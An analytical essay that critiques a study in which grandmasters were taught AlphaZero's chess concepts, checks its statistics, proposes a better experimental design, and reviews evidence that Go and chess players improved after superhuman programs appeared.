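Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of how far luck could have shifted the average, of 0.12, which doesn't fit their other numbers. If two concepts lost at least one position each and the net gain was 11, the other eight must have gained at least 13 in total. Even with those gains spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, putting the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. Luck alone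 is still unlikely to explain the result, but the result is much less secure than the paper suggests.

The improvement also depends heavily on Grandmaster 1, who accounted for five of the 11 extra positions solved and, having started at zero, could not have done worse. The other three grandmasters went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39. If we treat the puzzles as independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

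### Two puzzles from one concept

The players' comments were mostly appreciative. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a "very nice idea which is hard to spot" after seeing the solution. They also found the positions very complicated.

Schut and colleagues describe two puzzles from the same concept in detail. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, and the pawn on h6 is the only difference. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

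In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices the b-pawn by advancing it to b4, even though the white king stands behind it on b1. After studying the solution, the grandmaster saw why the queen move was useful but called the plan with b4 "not natural".

The grandmaster missed both moves at first and solved none of the four puzzles for this concept. After the lesson, the player solved two of four new ones, which Schut and colleagues tentatively read as a sign that people can learn the concept. This result alone is weak evidence. If a player had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle both before and after the lesson, they would score zero and then two or more about 8% of the time. Across 13 concepts, we would expect about one such case by chance.

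### What else could have raised the scores

The most important gap in the design is the lack of a control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues had a control for their student networks, some of which they taught with random AlphaZero positions. An hour studying other strong AlphaZero moves might have raised the grandmasters' scores just as much.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that players at this level always look for such moves, so priming should affect them less than it would weaker players. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a grandmaster in a tournament doesn't know whether the natural move is wrong. A player who has just seen a dozen solutions has a good idea of how often it is wrong in this set and what kind of move replaces it, which would help with every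 concept.

The positions were not labelled by concept, which makes it more likely that the players learned a general lesson. To learn one of the concepts, a player would have had an hour to notice which four of the 12 or 16 positions belonged together and work out what they shared. It would have been much easier to notice that AlphaZero often plays a quiet regrouping move instead of attacking.

Practice could also have helped, since the players had already spent two hours on the same kind of task. Differences in puzzle difficulty are less of a worry, because Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Chance differences add noise, which the larger standard error already reflects, but they don't bias the results towards improvement. They do make results for individual concepts hard to interpret, because only one player attempted each concept. Schut and colleagues also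 mention that "overthinking" may have affected the scores.

Another problem is that the players are scored on agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who finds a different move of equal strength, or who plays for practical chances, gets no credit. Scoring each move by how much it reduces the player's winning chances, according to an independent engine, would distinguish a good alternative from a mistake. It would also show whether the players chose better moves after the lesson or just moves more like AlphaZero's.

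*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's blog post on Lichess, raises another possibility, that grandmasters miss some of these moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero rather than because they lack a concept. The bishop move to g5 could be an example. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, as Schut and colleagues say, but the grandmaster may have missed that the weakness makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

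Schut and colleagues present the human study as a preliminary proof of concept. They think statistical conclusions would require a larger study, and that players might learn more if they had unlimited time or could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds.

### A test for learning a concept

To show that players had learned a concept, their improvement would have to be specific to that concept and carry over to positions where the remembered moves are useless. For example, half of the players could study prototypes of concept A and the other half prototypes of concept B. All of them would then solve a mix of new puzzles from both concepts. Learning A should help mainly with A's puzzles, whereas a general lesson about AlphaZero's style should help equally with both. Half of each group would take the two sets of test puzzles in the opposite order, so that a difference in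 difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

The new puzzles should differ in opening and pawn structure from the ones the players studied. Otherwise, a player could solve them by remembering that a certain bishop belongs on g5.

The test also needs positions in which the plan fails. The bishop puzzle provides a pair of positions for this, because the queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses without it. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero often gives up material would sacrifice the queen in both. Networks can be tested the same way, using near-identical positions where a tactic fails.

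To address the objection about calculation, some players could use an engine that evaluates any line they enter but never suggests a move. If they missed AlphaZero's moves only because they couldn't calculate far enough, they should find many of them with this engine and no lesson. If the moves never occurred to them, the engine would help much less.

Such an experiment would need many more players. Suppose half of the 22-point gain came from general lessons and half from the concepts. Players would then solve about 36% of puzzles on the concept they had not studied and 47% on the one they had. The experiment would need roughly 310 attempts at each kind of puzzle to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or 26 players attempting 12 of each. Twenty-six players of world-champion strength are not available, so researchers would have to recruit ordinary grandmasters or strong amateurs,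 and a concept that is new to them may already be known to other players.

No teaching study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this. Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. But they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy reasons, so others can't rescore the original one.

### Go players after the free programs

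Go provides evidence from far more people, over years instead of hours. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

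Shin and colleagues found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and they became associated with better decisions.

The timing suggests that players learned by using the programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have affected elite players, describes an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of human moves stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. The moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero, had been public since it beat the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. After the free program's release, quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

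*Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have limited their study in other ways, but together with the timing, the comparison is good evidence that the programs caused much of the improvement. It also supports Schut and colleagues' suggestion that grandmasters might learn more from questioning AlphaZero than from reading its preferred lines.

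It is harder to tell whether Go players learned concepts or moves. Because a program rates the quality of their moves, players who memorise its opening moves will score well as long as their opponents follow the same sequence. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions. Even a move that appears in no earlier human game can be a copy if the player found it with a program before the game.

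According to Scientific American, Shin and colleagues found that memorisation could not completely explain the better decisions and was unlikely to have caused the increase in new moves. Players may therefore have learned something more general, though the finding doesn't identify what. A stricter test would look only at moves made after a game has left every sequence that programs commonly recommend.

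### What chess players took from AlphaZero

Chess players had used superhuman engines for many years before AlphaZero, so a change in their play is harder to attribute to it. Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as a sudden change from outside the chess world and study its effect on human ideas. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they claim the first causal evidence that an AI trained without human examples affects how people produce ideas. A comparison of play before and after AlphaZero has to account for the neural-network engines that followed it, because players could study with those directly. This matters a lot when asking whether players learned from AlphaZero itself, but little when asking whether people learn from neural networks in general.

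Individual cases suggest the same conclusion but leave the same doubt. The Decoder reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said AlphaZero inspired his transformation as a player. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* describes a line for White against the Grünfeld Defence that became much more popular from 2019, when top players were adopting neural-network engines.

Players can prepare an opening line at home and repeat it at the board, so it is closer to a set of moves than to a concept. AlphaZero's habit of advancing the pawns at the edge of the board would be a better test of whether players had learned a concept, because it applies to many positions. Players who had learned it should advance these pawns more often in unfamiliar positions where an engine rates the advance as good, but no more often where it rates the advance as bad.

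### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones, where players thought it conceded too much territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Schut and colleagues use the move as their main example of machine knowledge that people lack.

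Experts could later explain the move in ordinary Go terms, as giving up territory at the side for influence in the centre. Players already knew that trade but had misjudged when it was worthwhile. As with AlphaZero's queen move to c1, people may have lacked a better sense of when to use a known idea, which examples can teach better than definitions.

A human player's surprise is a poor guide to whether a program has a new concept. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recalls that in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue built a positional advantage against the world champion Garry Kasparov and then denied him any counterplay, which surprised him so much that he accused the programmers of cheating. Yet Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people, and it was strong because it calculated far more lines than any human could.

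Experts can also easily produce an explanation after a move has been played, because they already know which move to justify. A better test of the explanation of move 37 would use positions that players have not seen. Some players would learn the explanation, others would see only the move, and both groups would judge whether a similar fifth-line move works in each new position. If the explanation captures what AlphaGo's move depended on, the first group should be better at recognising positions where such a move fails.
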